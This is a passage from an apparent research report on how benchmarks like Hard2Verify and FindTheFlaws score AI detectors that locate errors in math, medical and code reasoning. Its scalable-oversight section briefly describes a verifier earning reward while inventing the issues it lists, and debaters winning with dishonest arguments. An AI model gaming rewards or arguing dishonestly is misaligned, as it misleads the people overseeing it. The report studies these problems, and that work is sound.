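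The PRMs most often missed steps that relied on false outside knowledge (67.2%), while the language models most often missed miscalculations (36.3%). Extended reasoning might help with those, but the breakdown by error type covers only the models without it.

Sun and colleagues' labels have a different weakness from those in ProcessBench, because the annotators did not always judge independently. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees marked each solution, and when they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could change their answers over two rounds. Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of the solutions, half the rate of ProcessBench, but the lower rate doesn't show that the labels are better, since annotators could reach agreement after reading each other's reasons.

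## Hard2Verify: how much the ranking changes

Hard2Verify tests more directly than ProcessBench whether scoring location changes which detectors look best. Pandit and colleagues, who released it in October 2025, scored the same 29 detectors on whole-solution verdicts and on the location of the first error. The two rankings differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, drops from second place to sixth. But the two tasks also used different prompts, which account for much of the change near the top.

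### Three scores from one set of labels

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads and the Putnam, a North American university competition. More than three quarters of the solutions are to open-ended problems, so a detector usually can't just check a final answer. Fifty-two annotators, most of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled all 1,860 steps. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63.

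The annotators were strict about missing justification. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then assumed it held for a whole polynomial. The annotators marked that step wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, passed it without mentioning the gap.

On Ana's solution, the annotators would label the five steps right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, because steps 4 and 5 build on the mistake in step 3. Labels like these are enough for three tasks:

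- **Step level:** the detector labels every step, and each label counts separately.
- **Response level:** the solution counts as flawed if the detector labels any step wrong. This is the verdict.
- **First error:** the detector names the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench.

The step-level and response-level scores come from the same outputs, in which the detector lists yes-or-no labels. For the first-error task, the detector gets a separate prompt and must give the step number directly.

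Pandit and colleagues report "Balanced F1" for all three tasks. This is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct items and accuracy on incorrect ones, and it equals joint F1 only in the first-error task. GPT-5 scores 85.8 at step level, 89.5 at response level and 69.7 on first errors, so a Balanced F1 on Hard2Verify is hard to interpret unless the task is named. Among later studies, Zhou and colleagues score first errors, while *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) scores only whole-response verdicts. *FaithSieve* (2026), which uses formal checks to help find errors in proofs, avoids the confusion by calling the verdict score "binary accuracy" and the exact-location score "exact accuracy".

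The step-level score penalizes a wrong location less than joint F1 does. If a detector marks Ana's step 2 and everything after it as wrong, four of its five labels are right, but it gets no credit for location. This may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro is less than three points behind GPT-5 at step level but 17 behind on first errors.

### Two rankings and a third

These are the eight detectors with the best verdicts, with their rank among all 29 in brackets. Pandit and colleagues also worked out a first-error location from each critic's step labels, by taking the first step that it labelled wrong. The last column gives the joint F1 of those locations, with ranks among the 23 critics:

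| Detector | Verdict F1 | Joint F1, location prompt | Joint F1, from step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.52 (1) | 69.72 (1) | 75.66 (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.46 (2) | 52.46 (6) | 62.78 (4) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.71 (3) | 60.64 (2) | 64.81 (2) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.32 (4) | 45.28 (10) | 57.75 (6) |
| o3 | 82.58 (5) | 57.31 (5) | 60.61 (5) |
| GPT-5-Mini | 81.92 (6) | 60.04 (3) | 63.25 (3) |
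| o4-mini | 81.71 (7) | 57.62 (4) | 53.35 (8) |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.87 (8) | 50.78 (7) | 55.35 (7) |

The first two columns of scores differ in both metric and prompt. The first and last differ only in metric, because both scores come from the same outputs. From the first column to the second, Gemini falls four places and gpt-oss-20B falls six. From the first to the last, each falls only two. GPT-5 stays first throughout.

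The 23 critics move by an average of 2.3 places between the verdict ranking and the location-prompt ranking. They still move by an average of 1.7 places when both rankings use the same outputs. The prompt therefore explains only about a quarter of the overall movement, compared with at least half of the two most noticeable falls.

### Why the location prompt hurt

The published percentages fit a split of 42 sound solutions and 158 flawed ones, which makes it possible to recover the counts behind the scores:

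| Detector | Prompt | Sound solutions passed (of 42) | First errors located (of 158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Step labels | 34 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Location | 22 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Step labels | 38 | 67 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Location | 22 | 63 |
| GPT-5 | Step labels | 36 | 107 |
| GPT-5 | Location | 33 | 99 |
| o4-mini | Step labels | 41 | 58 |
| o4-mini | Location | 39 | 66 |

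Gemini located slightly more errors with the location prompt than with the other prompt, but its joint F1 fell because it rejected twelve more sound solutions. The joint F1 of gpt-oss-20B fell mostly for the same reason, as it rejected sixteen more sound solutions and located four fewer errors.

Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely, which helps strong models find errors. That fits the result for GPT-5, which located eight more errors when it labelled every step, but not the result for Gemini. The wording of the location prompt may be a better explanation. The instruction to "identify the first incorrect step in the solution" comes first, and the possibility that there is none comes only later. Nineteen of the 23 critics passed fewer sound solutions with this prompt, as one would expect if it encourages them to find something wrong.

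The best prompt also depends on the model. Seed-OSS-36B's joint F1 drops from 45.2 to 33.6 when the error location comes from step labels, while Gemini's rises by ten points. Pandit and colleagues advise users to test both prompts on their own detector.

Zhou and colleagues found further evidence that scores depend on how strict a detector is. Prompting Qwen3-8B to be more critical raised its joint F1 on Hard2Verify from 22.4, with a basic prompt, to 29.1. They also found that a model's leaning towards accepting or rejecting a step is detectable in its internal state just before it writes its check of that step. Their method predicts whether the solution is sound, then shifts the internal state towards leniency or strictness accordingly. This raised FARE-20B's joint F1 from 41.5 to 51.1 without retraining the model. Those two scores would place 13th and 7th in Pandit and colleagues' first-error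 ranking.

### What changes when only the metric does

When verdict and location come from the same outputs, S is the same for both, so the two scores differ only through M, the mislocated rejections:

| Detector | Flawed solutions rejected (of 158) | At the right step | At a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 148 | 107 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 143 | 81 | 62 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 131 | 82 | 49 |
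| gpt-oss-120B | 126 | 81 | 45 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 122 | 67 | 55 |
| o4-mini | 111 | 58 | 53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91 | 27 | 64 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 83 | 46 | 37 |

Gemini and GPT-5-Mini each passed 34 of the 42 sound solutions. Gemini rejected twelve more of the flawed solutions, so its verdict score is higher, but it located one fewer error.

The contrast is sharper between Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B. Both accepted 41 sound solutions, but Qwen3-8B rejected eight more flawed ones, so it scores higher on verdicts, 72.45 to 68.31. However, 70% of its rejections named the wrong step, and it scores lower on joint F1, 29.09 to 44.85.

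M can be even larger for the PRMs. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 95.9% of the flawed solutions but located the first error in only 5.5%, so its M is about 90 points. The PRMs' results are less certain than the critics'. The percentages suggest that Pandit and colleagues scored most of the PRMs on only 100 solutions, 18 of them sound.

### Two averages of the same two numbers

The choice between joint balanced accuracy and joint F1 can matter as much as the choice between verdicts and locations. These results all come from the location prompt:

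| Detector | S | L | Joint balanced accuracy | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.38% | 52.53% | 52.46% | 52.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.86% | 12.03% | 52.44% | 21.29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.62% | 1.27% | 49.44% | 2.50% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52.38% | 39.87% | 46.13% | 45.28% |

Gemini and GPT-4.1 have nearly the same balanced accuracy on Hard2Verify, but Gemini located 83 errors and GPT-4.1 only 19. Llama marked nearly everything as correct and located two errors, yet its balanced accuracy is higher than that of gpt-oss-20B, which located 63. Llama and gpt-oss-20B both score below 50%, which is what a detector would get by marking everything as correct.

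Joint F1 gives a more useful order here, but it doesn't show how many false alarms Gemini raises. If 90% of the solutions to be checked were sound, then with the accuracies in the table, GPT-4.1 would give the exact right answer on about 85% of all the solutions and Gemini on about 52%. Even GPT-4.1 would do worse than a detector that passed every solution, which would be right on 90%.

### A chance level of 50 is too high

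Pandit and colleagues define a random guesser as one with 50% accuracy on both correct and incorrect items, which gives a Balanced F1 of 50. They use this baseline for every task, and they describe the Qwen2.5-Math PRMs as "significantly below random guess performance" at finding the first error.

At step level, 50 is the right chance score, because a coin toss gives the right label half the time. It is also right for verdicts if the guesser tosses one coin per solution, but it is far too high for locating first errors. Hard2Verify's solutions average 9.3 steps. At that length, a guesser who flips a coin to decide whether a solution has an error, and names a random step if so, has a joint F1 of about 9.7%. The best blind guesser reaches about 12%. Knowing where first errors tend to fall would help, as on ProcessBench, but the score would still be far below 50.

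Most of the detectors look considerably better when compared with the coin-flipper's 9.7%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 37.3%, nearly four times as much. Only three of the 29 detectors score lower than the coin-flipper: the two Skywork PRMs and Llama-3.3-70B.

The 50 level also seems to have caused a mistake in the paper's text. Pandit and colleagues write that Seed-OSS-36B beats random guessing on first errors and Qwen3-30B-A3B does not. But in their table, Qwen's Balanced F1 is 50.51 and Seed's is 45.18, and both models exceed 50 on balanced accuracy.

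### Which differences exceed sampling error?

Two hundred solutions are enough to show that GPT-5 is better than Llama-3.3-70B, but not to determine the order of most detectors ranked next to each other. With 42 sound solutions, an S of 81% has a 95% margin of about ±12 points, and with 158 flawed ones, an L of 51% has a margin of about ±8. The leading detectors' joint F1 scores therefore have margins of roughly ±6 to ±9 points, and two of these detectors must differ by about 9 to 11 points for the gap to be distinguishable from sampling noise.

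The detectors ranked second to seventh on verdicts are all within four points of each other. Gemini's second place was therefore never secure, and neither was gpt-oss-20B's fourth. In the table below, bold marks gaps that exceed the margin calculated for that pair:

| Pair | Verdict F1 | Joint F1, location prompt | Joint F1, from step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.52, 85.46 | **69.72, 52.46** | **75.66, 62.78** |
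| Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120B | 85.46, 83.71 | 52.46, 60.64 | 62.78, 64.81 |
| gpt-oss-20B and o3 | 83.32, 82.58 | **45.28, 57.31** | 57.75, 60.61 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B | 72.45, 68.31 | 34.26, 43.05 | **29.09, 44.85** |
| Qwen2.5-14B and Kimi K2 | **63.23, 51.66** | **18.86, 31.40** | 23.04, 23.33 |

Gemini falls to sixth, but its gaps to the four detectors that overtook it are all within the margin. With the location prompt, gpt-oss-20B falls clearly behind o3, GPT-5-Mini and o4-mini, but these gaps shrink to within the margin when the outputs are the same.

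A reversal is convincing only if one critic clearly leads on verdicts and the other on location. Of the 253 pairs of critics, only Qwen2.5-14B and Kimi K2 meet that standard when the prompts differ, and with so many pairs, one could easily meet it by chance. No pair meets it with the same outputs.

The case for scoring location holds even without such reversals. The metric's clearest effect on Hard2Verify is to reveal differences among detectors whose verdicts are about equally good. On the same outputs, verdict scores don't reliably distinguish GPT-5 from Gemini, or Qwen3-8B from Qwen3-Next-80B, but joint F1 separates each pair by at least 13 points.

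These margins are approximate. We calculated them as if the two detectors in a pair were independent, but both were scored on the same solutions, which probably makes the true margins somewhat narrower. But several solutions often answer the same problem, which makes the true margins wider.

Running a detector again can also change its score. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3.6-27B three times on Hard2Verify with the same settings and got step-level scores of 60.7, 58.0 and 49.3. Three runs of gpt-oss-120B scored much closer together, between 67.3 and 69.3.

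The ranking may also be biased by who wrote the sound solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are also detectors in the ranking, wrote 38 of the 42, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the other four. Both GPT-5 and Gemini were more likely to pass a correct step if they had written it themselves. Gemini passed 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's.

### Results from 2026

Wang and colleagues tested newer models on Hard2Verify, but only at step level, so their results don't give L. The ranges are 95% intervals:

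| Detector | Step-level Balanced F1 | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 ± 2.8 | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 ± 3.7 | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 ± 3.4 | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 ± 3.7 | 56.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 ± 4.4 | 55.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 65.4 ± 4.5 | 50.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 83.1 in the original study. A real decline that large would be odd, and the prompt is again a likely cause. Wang and colleagues asked for a list of defects and told the detectors to leave out any they couldn't describe specifically, which probably discourages borderline objections. The same gpt-oss-120B scored 74.6 with the original prompt. Wang and colleagues compared the two prompts only on GPT-5.4, which lost just 1.4 points.

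This matters for the main result, in which three copies of gpt-oss-120B judged each solution independently and then debated their findings. This raised the score to 82.3, well above Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The debate clearly helps gpt-oss-120B, but it is less clear whether it beats those other models when they use their best prompts, since the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher on its own.

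Their results also show why majority voting works badly for locating errors. Several detectors may all see that a solution is flawed but object to different steps, so no single step gets a majority. Across their panels, voting caught only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps. Combining all the objections worked much better and gave most of the benefit of the debate. Zhou and colleagues found something similar for first errors. With eight votes, Qwen3-8B passed 92.1% of the sound solutions instead of 78.6%, but its L rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%.

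*AdvancedMathBench* has more recent results on a comparable task. On one part of the benchmark, the models scored as follows (the balanced accuracy is calculated here):

| Detector | Sound proofs passed | Errors correctly identified | Joint balanced accuracy | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.5% | 47.2% | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 41.4% | 70.4% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 53.3% | 63.7% | 58.5% | 58.0% |
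| gpt-oss-120B | 95.9% | 32.5% | 64.2% | 48.5% |

GPT-5.5 identifies the most errors but rejects almost half of the sound proofs. It ties with Gemini on joint F1 but trails it by twelve points on balanced accuracy, where gpt-oss-120B also beats it. So the choice of average still affects how more recent models compare, although these tests don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make errors easier to find by having a model rewrite each proof as short blocks, each with its own explicit assumptions and conclusions. A detector then checks each block separately. On Hard2Verify, they ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. The detector caught about 90% of the wrong steps with or without the rewriting, but the rewriting reduced the number of correct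 steps it flagged per proof by 28%.

Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that giving the right location is only a proxy for finding the real error. They therefore built a small test from expert reviews of AI-written research proofs, in which the detector must quote the faulty passage and explain what is wrong. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the test's 24 errors when it read the proofs as written and 66% when it checked them in blocks, a difference of about three errors. In both cases, about three quarters of its objections matched a reviewer's.

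## FindTheFlaws: describing the error instead of numbering the step

Some errors are omissions with no step number, so a detector has to describe them in words. One medical exam question describes a woman on long-term treatment for a blood clot and asks which clotting factor comes first in the pathway that her treatment targets. GPT-4 discussed several drugs and chose factor X. The clinician who reviewed the answer objected that it ignored a raised prothrombin time, a laboratory result that points to the pathway starting with factor VII.

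In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), each detector read a question and a proposed solution, described any errors it found, and ended with a verdict of "correct" or "flawed". The researchers calculated two scores from the same outputs. "Match" scores the verdicts. "Error-grading" is the share of flawed solutions for which a language model judges that the detector's description of the error fits the expert's.

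### The datasets

The material comes in five groups:

- **Adversarial MedQA:** 222 answers by GPT-4 to medical exam questions, mostly ones it got wrong. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question.
- **GPQA Diamond Plus:** 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a sound solution and a deceptive one. GPT-4 drafted the deceptive solutions, and experts rewrote most of them to fool non-experts.
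- **Modified TheoremQA:** 95 questions, mainly in mathematics and science, each with a sound solution and a copy into which GPT-4 inserted an error.
- **Python650:** short programs, with arguments by GPT-4 that they do or don't work. In the version called Meta Python650, the detector judges the argument instead of the program.
- **CELS:** arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. At least two experts reviewed every sentence, and detectors judge each sentence separately.

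For GPQA and TheoremQA, the experts' reference is the location of the first error, so error-grading comes close to L. For the other datasets, the reference is an expert's description of what is wrong.

### Why a judge's reasons matter for oversight

Recchia and colleagues built the datasets for research on scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. They discuss three such methods:

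- In critique, a model lists the problems in a piece of work to help a person or another model judge it.
- In debate, two strong models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge.
- In a prover-verifier game, a strong model writes a solution that a weaker, trusted model must be able to check.

Researchers usually test these methods by checking whether the judge reaches the right verdict. For instance, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied judges' accuracy after a debate, taking account of their prior beliefs. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the verifier is trained to tell proofs with correct answers from proofs with incorrect ones.

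Recchia and colleagues worry that a judge could do well on such tests by using a shortcut, such as distrusting a certain style of argument. The shortcut might stop working on harder problems, and nobody could tell this from verdict scores on easier ones. A judge that correctly identifies the flaw is less likely to depend on a shortcut.

Reasons could also help explain why a method fails. If debate works less well on harder questions, judges may be making more random mistakes, or debaters may be winning with bad arguments. The second is worse because training would then reward dishonesty. Verdict accuracy falls in both cases, but comparing the debaters' claims with known flaws could show which is happening.

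*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this problem in training. Its verifier listed the issues in a proof and then scored the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward depended on how close the score was to an expert's, so the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof while inventing the issues. To fix this, a second model was trained to rate whether the listed issues existed and justified the score, and the reward was multiplied by this rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the scores stayed equally accurate, so a test of verdicts alone would have missed the improvement. But the improvement was measured by the same model that helped set the reward, so the verifier may have partly learned what that model rates highly.

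Rewarding good reasons may improve verdicts too. In *AdvancedMathBench*, a verifier trained this way had a verdict F1 of 69.0, compared with 66.4 for one trained on verdicts alone. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference could be due to chance. Neither of the two experiments nor FindTheFlaws tested the argument's central claim, that judges with better reasons stay more reliable as problems get harder.

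### The best scores

Recchia and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The table gives the best score on each dataset with its 95% interval. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the match score of a detector that passes everything.

| Dataset | Best match (F1) | Best error-grading | Match from passing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
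| Adversarial MedQA | 0.937 (0.892–0.981) | 0.804 (0.741–0.867) | 0.437 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.799 (0.752–0.846) | 0.691 (0.624–0.758) | 0.667 |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.872 (0.819–0.925) | 0.874 (0.808–0.939) | 0.667 |
| Meta Python650 | 0.970 (0.956–0.984) | 0.768 (0.735–0.802) | 0.508 |
| CELS Law | 0.901 (0.875–0.927) | 0.819 (0.746–0.892) | 0.671 |
| CELS Lojban | 0.903 (0.873–0.932) | 0.866 (0.834–0.897) | 0.552 |
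| CELS Surgery | 0.936 (0.921–0.951) | 0.819 (0.760–0.877) | 0.814 |

Match is an F1 score with sound solutions as the positive class, while error-grading is a percentage of the flawed solutions. So subtracting the error-grading score from the match score doesn't give M, the share of flawed solutions rejected for the wrong reason. On TheoremQA the difference is slightly negative, which a share can't be.

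The two best scores may also belong to different models. They apparently do on CELS Law, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the error-grading score of 0.819 and its match score was 0.898.

Match has another problem, shown in the last column. A detector that passes everything scores 0.667 on GPQA and 0.814 on surgery, so a high match score can be weak evidence that a detector finds flaws. On GPQA, the best model scores only 13 points more than a detector that passes everything.

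### Why GPT-4o fell behind on GPQA

On GPQA, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini on match but worse on error-grading. Recchia and colleagues conclude that recognizing that a solution is flawed and identifying the flaw are different abilities.

The extended version of the paper, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), has a fuller breakdown for five older models. They don't include Opus 4, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows the same contrast with GPT-4o. M and joint F1 are calculated here, on the assumption that a detector rejected every solution whose error it described correctly:

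| Detector | Match (F1) | Sound passed (S) | Flawed rejected | Error identified (L) | M | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.700 | 58.1% | 92.1% | 65.4% | 26.7% | 61.6% |
| o3-mini | 0.695 | 55.5% | 95.8% | 61.8% | 34.0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.691 | 65.9% | 74.9% | 41.0% | 33.9% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.582 | 54.2% | 68.1% | 31.4% | 36.6% | 39.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.531 | 37.7% | 95.8% | 53.4% | 42.4% | 44.2% |

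GPT-4o and o3-mini have almost the same match score and almost the same M. But GPT-4o identified a 21-point smaller share of the errors and rejected a 21-point smaller share of the flawed solutions. Its match score was still close to o3-mini's because it passed more of the sound solutions. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a solution, it identified the right error 55% of the time, compared with 64% for o3-mini. The gap in identified errors is therefore partly due to the models' reasons and partly due to how readily they reject solutions. If GPT-4o had rejected as many flawed solutions as o3-mini, with reasons of the same quality as before, that gap would have shrunk by about half.

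Error-grading can't replace a joint score because, like the location and reason scores in MR-GSM8K, it doesn't penalize false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is third on error-grading, well ahead of GPT-4o, even though it rejected 62% of the sound solutions. On joint F1, GPT-4o is ahead again.

The medical answers are a clearer case of right verdicts with wrong reasons. Llama 3.3 rejected only 38 of the 160 flawed answers, and its description of the error matched the clinician's in eight of those 38. o3-mini's description matched in 106 of its 125 correct rejections. A researcher using Llama to judge a medical debate would have little reason to trust even its correct rejections.

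### When the sentence is right but the reason is wrong

In CELS, a detector that rejects a flawed sentence has already located the error. Any further loss on error-grading comes from the explanation, as with right steps and wrong reasons in MR-GSM8K. These are results for the same five models:

| Subject | Flawed sentences rejected | Rejected with a matching reason | Largest gap for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
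| Surgery | 48–85% | 45–82% | 4 points |
| Law | 45–86% | 35–82% | 10 points |
| Lojban | 59–92% | 35–72% | 36 points |

In surgery, a detector that identifies the flawed sentence nearly always gives the expert's reason too. When a sentence makes only one medical claim, there are few wrong reasons to give for rejecting it. In Lojban, every model's score drops by at least 18 points when the reason must also be right. One argument, for example, splits a Lojban sentence into subject, predicate and object at the wrong words. A detector could easily reject the split without identifying the rule it breaks, which is that certain words can only end a phrase, not begin one.

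Locating an error is therefore a good proxy for understanding it in some subjects and a poor one in others. The law results are the least certain because they come from only ten questions.

### Right conclusion, wrong argument

The hardest test is Alt Meta Python650. Each argument in it reaches the right conclusion about whether a program works but gives a faulty reason, so the detector can't find the fault by checking the conclusion. The best model scored 0.401, and the expert baseline was 0.264.

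The same models do much better when the conclusion is wrong, which Recchia and colleagues take as a sign that flaws are easier for models to find in such arguments. In the extended version, o3-mini identified the error in 59.9% of the arguments with a wrong conclusion but only 23.6% of those with a right one. Their interpretation would fit the audit of CoT-Pass@k, where judges mostly approved damaged reasoning if the final answer was right.

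But the experts' score drops just as sharply, from 0.596 to 0.264. Two programmers reviewed each argument, and usually only one found a fault. The researchers used that programmer's comment as the reference for scoring the other. The baseline therefore mostly reflects how rarely two programmers noticed the same fault, and it doesn't show that the best model is better than a programmer at this task.

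Some of the faults are also slight. In a published example from Python650, a program should print the heights of the three tallest mountains, but it skips repeated heights. In its argument against the program, GPT-4 correctly identifies this error, but one annotator objected that the explanation was only "somewhat correct" and should be more specific. A detector could reasonably report no flaw in this argument.

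### Can a language model grade descriptions?

A program can check a step number automatically, but deciding whether two descriptions of an error mean the same thing takes judgment. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model for this. The paper calls it Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gives the identifier of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models were also among the detectors, so the grader may have favored descriptions written in its own style. The researchers acknowledge a possible bias towards certain styles of explanation.

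The grader's instructions require the detector's and the expert's explanations to explicitly mention the same errors, so a detector that raises a valid objection the expert missed gets no credit. The instructions don't cover extra objections, however, so a detector could list ten possible problems and get credit because one of them is right.

Other studies handle this differently. The grader in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) is given the error planted in an answer and must give zero for a generic complaint or for naming a different error. *AdvancedMathBench* penalizes unfounded objections but gives partial credit. A rejection earns 1 if it covers all the relevant errors, 0.75 if it is basically right, and 0.5 even if the match is poor. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs and scored 55.1%, an average of about 0.75 per rejection. All its reasons could have been basically right,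 or half could have been poor and the other half complete, so the score is hard to compare with L.

Such graders also vary in how often they agree with people. The grader in *AdvancedMathBench* agreed with experts 96.7% of the time, far more often than GPT-4-Turbo did on MR-GSM8K. One grader's agreement with people on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well a different grader will agree with them on another.

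Expert disagreement also limits the scores. The two clinicians who reviewed each medical question chose the same answer only 60.8% of the time. Recchia and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of the two clinicians agreed with the official answer. A separate clinician, tested like the models, scored 0.344 on error-grading, far below the best model's 0.804. That clinician also accepted more than half of the flawed answers, so the low score probably reflects missed errors more than differences in wording.

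For GPQA, the researchers showed o3 the sound and the flawed solution side by side and asked it for the first error. It agreed with the experts only 78.5% of the time (72.7–84.4%). The best detector scored 69.1% without seeing the sound solution, so its score may be closer to the practical limit than it appears.

### Scoring the released outputs jointly

Recchia and colleagues released their full evaluation outputs, so anyone can calculate joint scores for the newer models without running them again. Each verdict and its description come from the same output, which avoids Hard2Verify's problem of different prompts. S and joint F1 are calculated as before. L becomes the share of flawed solutions with the verdict "flawed" and a description the grader accepted. M becomes the share with that verdict and a description the grader rejected.

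L needs both conditions because a detector might mention the real error and still pass the solution, and averages don't show how often that happens. Intervals should come from resampling whole questions, since the sound and flawed solutions in GPQA and TheoremQA answer the same questions. Before trusting small differences, a researcher should have people grade a sample of the descriptions, including some with several objections.

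## Where an error begins and where it shows

Scoring detectors by exact location assumes that each flawed solution has one true first error. But a step can look acceptable until later steps show that it is a mistake. A detector that flags the later point may have identified the mistake correctly, yet it gets no credit.

### A mistake that shows one step late

Suppose a problem asks for the sum of all numbers x for which x² − 3x = 2x − 6. A solution goes like this:

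1. The left side equals x(x − 3).
2. The right side equals 2(x − 3).
3. Dividing both sides by x − 3 gives x = 2.
4. So 2 is the only solution.
5. The sum of the solutions is 2.

x = 3 is also a solution, because it makes both sides zero, so the correct sum is 5. An annotator would probably mark step 3, since dividing by x − 3 is valid only when x is not 3.

A careful detector could instead accept step 3, because the solution it gives is correct and the writer might still deal with x = 3 separately. Step 4 then rules out any other solution, which is false, so the detector rejects that step and explains that the division lost x = 3. It has found the flaw, but its exact-match score is zero, the same as for a detector that wrongly rejects the factoring in step 2.

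The annotator's choice is more useful for repairing a solution. Samanta and colleagues found that restarting after the first error repairs a solution less often than restarting at or before it. But if the aim is to learn whether the detector analyzed the reasoning correctly, the difference between steps 3 and 4 hardly matters.

### Checking each step from both sides

In a September 2026 paper, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that detectors that read forward often name the step where a mistake shows instead of the step where it began. Their method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), uses an ordinary language model without further training. It checks each step in two ways:

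- **Incoming check:** do the problem and the earlier steps support this step?
- **Outgoing check:** is this step a valid basis for the next one? The last step passes automatically.

The *first forward rejection* is the first step that fails the incoming check. The *earliest exposure* is the first step that fails either check.

In the equation example, a lenient incoming check passes step 3 and fails step 4. The outgoing check fails step 3, because the division doesn't justify the claim that 2 is the only solution. The error is therefore first exposed at step 3, which matches the annotator's label.

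PRO then looks for the step where the error began. If a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, PRO splits that step and the next into smaller pieces and checks them again. Once PRO has selected an exposed step, a model lists up to five possible origins, including that step. PRO rewrites each candidate, tests whether the new version passes both checks, and uses the results to choose one.

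The rewriting test can count against the step where the error began. In the notebook solution from the first section, correcting step 3 gives a discount of $6, but step 4 still subtracts $10. The corrected step fails the outgoing check because it no longer matches step 4. The final choice also depends on other evidence, so it can still be correct.

### What the two theorems prove

Wang and colleagues prove two theorems about exposure. The first is that the earliest exposure never comes later than the first forward rejection, and sometimes comes earlier. This follows from the definitions, since adding a second way to flag an error can move the first flag earlier but never later. Adding flags at random would have the same effect, so the theorem gives no reason to think the earlier position is more accurate.

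The second theorem is that incoming checks alone cannot determine the earliest exposure. The proof compares two solutions in which every step passes the incoming check. Step 1 fails the outgoing check in one solution, and nothing fails in the other. A rule that uses only incoming checks gives the same answer for both, although their earliest exposures differ. The proof is valid but nearly circular, because outgoing checks are part of the definition of exposure.

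Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither theorem identifies the true origin. A similar argument shows that even both checks together can't always identify it, because a failed outgoing check shows that two steps don't fit together but not which of them is wrong. Suppose step 3 instead reads, "If x is not 3, dividing both sides by x − 3 gives x = 2." Step 3 is now correct, and step 4 is the first error. But the checks give the same results as before, so the earliest exposure is still step 3, one step too early.

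The gap between where an error begins and where it shows also depends on how strictly each step is checked as it arrives. A checker that tested whether step 3 holds for every x would reject the original version without looking ahead. In mathematics, then, the gap often results from lenient checking. It may be harder to avoid in medicine, where an early diagnosis can fit the evidence so far and still be wrong.

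### Does PRO find more errors?

Wang and colleagues compared PRO with three other methods:

- **Whole-solution checking** reads the solution in a single pass.
- **Graph of Verification (GoV)** checks blocks of steps in order, using only what came before.
- **Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains (PARC)**, from Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, checks each step against only the earlier steps it depends on.

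They ran the methods with four models: Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B. One test used the 400 school-level GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench. The other used 450 pieces of medical reasoning, of which 225 were unmodified and 225 were versions with an injected error. These are averages over the four models, calculated here from the published accuracies:

| Method | ProcessBench: S | L | Joint F1 | Medical: S | L | Joint F1 |
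|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 91.3% | 65.2% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| PARC | 82.8% | 67.0% | 73.7% | 81.0% | 25.6% | 38.2% |
| GoV | 95.2% | 71.9% | 81.8% | 77.4% | 25.7% | 37.1% |
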